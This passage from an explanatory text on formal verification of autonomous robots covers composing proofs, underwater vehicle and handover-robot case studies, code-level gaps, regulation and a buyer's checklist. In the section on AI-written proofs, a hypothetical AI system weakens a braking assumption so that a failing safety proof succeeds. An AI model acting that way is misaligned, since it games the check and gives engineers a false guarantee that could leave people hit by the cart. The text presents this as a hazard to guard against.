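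Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to combine such results. Suppose the detector guarantees G₁ whenever assumption A₁ holds, and the controller guarantees G₂ whenever A₂ holds. If G₁ implies A₂, the two together guarantee G₂ whenever A₁ holds.

It is easy to overlook that one component's proven guarantee is weaker than what another component's proof assumes. Suppose one team proves that the detector reports every person within 4 m. Another team proves the controller safe on the assumption that it receives a report of every person within 5.71 m, the distance the cart needs at 2 m/s if people walk at up to 1.5 m/s. Both proofs are correct, but the combined system can still hit someone. A person walking towards the cart may be just over 4 m away when the controller commands acceleration. The detector reports the person in time for the next control decision and the cart brakes, but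 it is still moving at about 0.9 m/s when they collide.

The teams could extend the detector's range to 5.71 m or limit the cart to 1.5 m/s, at which it needs a range of just under 4 m. They could also make the results fit together by assuming that nobody walks faster than 0.72 m/s, but that assumption would be false.

Assumptions can also be circular. The detector's guarantee might assume that the cart stays below 2 m/s, because faster driving blurs the image, while the proof that the controller keeps to this limit assumes that the detector works. Both could then fail together without either proof being wrong. The argument is valid if it starts with the cart at rest and shows, step by step, that each part's correct behaviour up to one decision ensures that the other part's assumption holds until the next.

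Farrell and colleagues describe a rover whose parts each have an assumption and a guarantee in a shared logic, so that engineers can check every part with the technique that suits it. They consider the general problem of combining the results open. A proof and a test series justify different degrees of confidence, and two techniques may not even check the same property.

### An underwater vehicle

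Several research teams have worked on an underwater vehicle from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The vehicle follows a pipeline to inspect it and has to avoid obstacles.

In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020) tried to prove that a neural network steers the vehicle around an obstacle. The full simulator model was too complicated for reachability analysis, so they kept the controller but used two more neural networks in place of the sonar and a step that rescales the controller's output. They also replaced the equations of motion with linear ones fitted to simulator recordings. On a recorded trajectory, the simpler model's position differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 m on average.

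Proofs for three of the four scenarios, which last up to 30 s, show that the vehicle stays more than 2 m from the obstacle's centre. The result for the other scenario, which starts within 17 m of the obstacle, was inconclusive. Each proof allows the starting values to vary by only 0.0001, so it covers little more than a single starting point.

The error of 0.6 m is not small compared with the safety margin, although the researchers call it relatively small because the vehicle is 2 m long. The obstacle is a box with 1 m sides, so its corners are 0.71 m from its centre, and the vehicle's bow is about 1 m from its own centre. If the two centres are 2 m apart, as little as 0.29 m of water may separate the vehicle from the box. The proof is more convincing for the scenario in which the vehicle never comes within 12 m of the obstacle.

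In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) monitored the assumptions behind their proof that a controller keeps a vehicle between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 s. The proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading are in a range where verification succeeded, and that the vehicle moves and senses as the model predicts. One monitor per assumption estimates the probability that it holds. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product of their probabilities, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

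Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on 194 simulated runs, with a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin that limited the vehicle's turns. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle had only a 6% chance of staying safe, so the monitors were checking the right assumptions. But the combined estimate was off by about 11 percentage points on average, and they suggest using such estimates as an early warning rather than a final verdict. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, adds that a learned component's estimate of its own uncertainty gets worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

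*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates the risk of a collision during operation. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which shows how a threat can lead to a loss of control and then to harm, and what barriers might prevent this. The rate of harm is the rate of the threat multiplied by each barrier's probability of failure. If an obstacle appears twice an hour, normal steering fails to avoid it 10% of the time and the emergency manoeuvre fails 20% of the time, the result is 0.04 collisions an hour. The method updates these probabilities as the vehicle's condition changes, but assumes that the barriers fail independently in any given condition.

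In one simulated run, a thruster lost power and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested the method more thoroughly on a simulated car, where the estimates followed the actual number of collisions but were too high in the most dangerous conditions.

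These studies use different controllers and vehicle models, so we can't combine their guarantees into a proof about one vehicle. To get such a proof, a team would have to prove obstacle avoidance and pipeline following for the same controller, and monitor the assumptions of both proofs.

### A robot that hands over table legs

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied three methods to one task in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. A humanoid robot, BERT 2, picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers required 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory.

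| | Probabilistic model checking | Simulation | Experiments with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | almost 100% | 80% | 88% |
| After corrections | 88.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% (not repeated) |

The disagreement between the results was more useful than their final agreement. In the simulation, the robot dropped the leg in about 20% of attempts, a failure the formal model didn't allow for. The real robot dropped it in only 3 of 100 separate trials, so the simulation also needed correcting. The formal model also let the robot repeat a failed sensor reading until it succeeded, but the measured error rates were for whole handovers.

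After the corrections, the formal model's overall success rate is the product of four success rates: 92.9% for sensing pressure, 96.9% for locating the hand, 98% for gripping and 99.8% for planning the motion. The first three come from the same 100 handovers as the experimental figure, so the model was bound to give nearly the same result. Webster and colleagues also adjusted the simulated person's pulling force by trial and error until the failure rate roughly matched. The agreement shows that they had found the main causes of failure, but it does not independently confirm the 88%. With 100 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. This is enough to conclude that the robot meets the laboratory requirement and fails the factory one, at least for people like the ten volunteers, all of whom had practised and eight of whom had a background in robotics.

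For other requirements, the same wording described different properties in simulation and in experiments. For example, "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object" held in all 446 simulated cases but in only 88 of 98 real ones. In the simulation, "ready" meant that the sensors reported readiness, so a sensor error could not violate the requirement, whereas in the experiments it meant that the person really was ready.

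The opposite requirement, that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready, matters more for safety. The model checker found that it held with probability 1, but in that model the person always behaves correctly and the sensors never wrongly report readiness. The researchers set the rate of false reports to zero because they had seen none in their trials, but none could have occurred because every volunteer was ready every time. The simulation passed 53 relevant cases, but it also relied on the sensors to determine readiness. The three methods therefore produced almost no evidence about whether the robot would let go of a table leg before the person was ready.

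Each method also found something the others missed or couldn't represent. One of 500 simulations ended in a software crash that never happened in the experiments. The real robot exceeded its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 runs, a fault the formal model couldn't represent because it did not include speeds.

### The gap between model and code

A proof about the cart's equations doesn't cover mistakes in its program. Suppose the software reads the laser scanner through a buffer that always delivers the previous measurement. At 2 m/s, the true gap is then 0.2 m shorter than the distance the software reads. The cart accelerates with a pallet 2.21 m away and hits it at about 0.6 m/s, although the braking rule is correct.

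Engineers can narrow this gap by proving properties of the code itself. A code proof could show that the braking function never returns "accelerate" for a distance of 2.41 m or less. It would not catch the old measurement unless the function's stated conditions required a current one, and engineers would then have to prove that the calling program supplies it. Another paper called *Case Study* extends safety theorems about an underwater vehicle's heading controller to its source code. Engineers often add noise filters and output limits to the textbook version of such a controller, so a proof about the textbook equations no longer covers the code that the vehicle runs.

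Generating the code from the verified model avoids the mistakes of translating it by hand, but engineers then have to trust the generator and any handwritten code around the generated code. For the cart, that handwritten code might include the buffer.

A third option is to compare recorded runs with the model, though this checks only those runs. Farrell and colleagues describe a firefighting drone whose developers generate a simulation from a formal model and test whether the drone's observed behaviour conforms to the model. For the cart, engineers could check every 0.1 s step of a recording in the same way. They would need an external instrument to measure the gap, because the software's log would contain the same outdated distances.

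Hardware can also behave differently from the model. Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, had undergone formal verification, but Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems*, report that a joint sensor fault produced readings that looked like high torque. The control system froze for safety and waited for instructions from Houston. Researchers later ran monitors on Robonaut2 hardware that could tell such faults apart.

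### Specifications and proofs written by AI

AI systems increasingly write models, specifications and proofs. Language models draft the specifications in AutoCedar and VeriGuard, and an AI assistant helped write the verifier Vibecheck. If a reliable checker accepts a proof, it matters little who wrote it, but no checker can determine whether the theorem is the one the warehouse needs.

Suppose an AI system has failed to prove that the cart is safe with a shorter threshold. It changes the assumed minimum braking from 1 to 1.5 m/s², which reduces the required distance from 2.41 m to 1.68 m, and the proof succeeds. The real brakes haven't changed, so the cart may now hit a pallet at about 1.2 m/s. Most of the errors listed in *Neuro-Formal Verification* were of this kind.

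As a precaution, engineers can settle the requirement and the assumptions before the AI system starts, and let it change only the proof. If it also has to write the specification, reviewers can test the specification on runs whose correct verdict they already know. A specification that accepts the collision with the pallet 2.05 m away is wrong, no matter how good the proof is. When proofs take less work, engineers have more time for this review and for measuring the brakes, which requires physical tests.

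### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators already accept proofs as evidence about conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to the DO-178C standard for airborne software, lets a company replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The company must justify that the method is sound and its assumptions are reasonable, and it must still run tests on the target computer.

That process relies on tracing code to written requirements, which is difficult for a neural network because nobody wrote its weights to meet individual requirements. According to *GURU*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and its US counterpart calls for independent verification throughout a learned component's development. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still working on a joint standard for that process. A proof about a network can contribute to such an assessment, but it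 doesn't replace evidence about the training data or the conditions of use.

For road vehicles, a manufacturer following UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, needs a safety case, also called an assurance case, but not a formal proof. *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) defines an assurance case as a credible argument for safety, underpinned by evidence, and connects an underwater vehicle's assurance case to machine-checked proofs. An assurance case can also cite measurements, so the cart's could use a theorem to support the braking rule and brake tests to support the 1 m/s² figure.

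### A checklist for claims

Suppose a manufacturer advertises the cart as "formally verified never to hit people". A buyer could ask:

1. What exactly did somebody prove?
2. Which model is the proof about, and what connects that model to the code?
3. Which assumptions does the proof need?
4. What is the evidence for each assumption?
5. For which conditions of use is that evidence valid?
6. What happens when an assumption fails?

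The theorem establishes only passive safety and doesn't cover deliveries. The model covers straight-line motion towards a person, but not a long load that swings sideways when the cart turns. The buyer should also ask whether the manufacturer proved the braking code correct or only tested it, and whether anybody checked that the proof isn't vacuous.

The table applies the questions about assumptions to a cart with a top speed of 2 m/s and a detector range of 5.71 m.

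| Assumption | Suitable evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the cart at 1 m/s² or more | Brake tests with a full load on this floor, plus a monitor | Limit the speed to 1.5 m/s, which is safe for braking as weak as 0.7 m/s² |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s | Measurements of people in the warehouse and a rule against running | Brake at once, although the cart may not stop in time |
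| The detector reports everybody within 5.71 m | Tests with many people, clothes and lighting conditions | The cart can't notice the miss by itself, so it needs a different kind of sensor as a backup |
| The software makes a decision at least every 0.1 s | Timing analysis of the code on the cart's computer | A separate timer applies the brakes |

The detector's backup should not be a second copy of the same network, because it would miss the same people. GURU reports a similar concern in nuclear power, where the main worry about digital control systems is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

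The conditions of use follow from the evidence. If the manufacturer tested the brakes on dry concrete and the detector in daylight, the claim covers a dry, well-lit warehouse with a level floor. It doesn't cover forklifts, which can approach much faster than 1.5 m/s. If something relevant changes, such as the floor coating or the detector's software, the claim lapses until somebody repeats the affected tests and proofs.

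Even with good evidence for each assumption, a proof can leave a noticeable share of operating hours uncovered. Suppose each of the four assumptions holds during 99% of operating hours. In the worst case, their failures never overlap, and the proof covers only 96% of the hours. If the failures are independent, it covers 96.06%, and if they always coincide, 99%. A cart that runs for 2,000 hours a year could spend up to 80 of them in conditions the proof doesn't cover.

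Most of those hours would probably pass without a collision, because a collision also requires somebody to be in the way. But the failures may come when a collision is most likely. During a fire, people run, smoke hides them from the detector, and sprinklers wet the floor.
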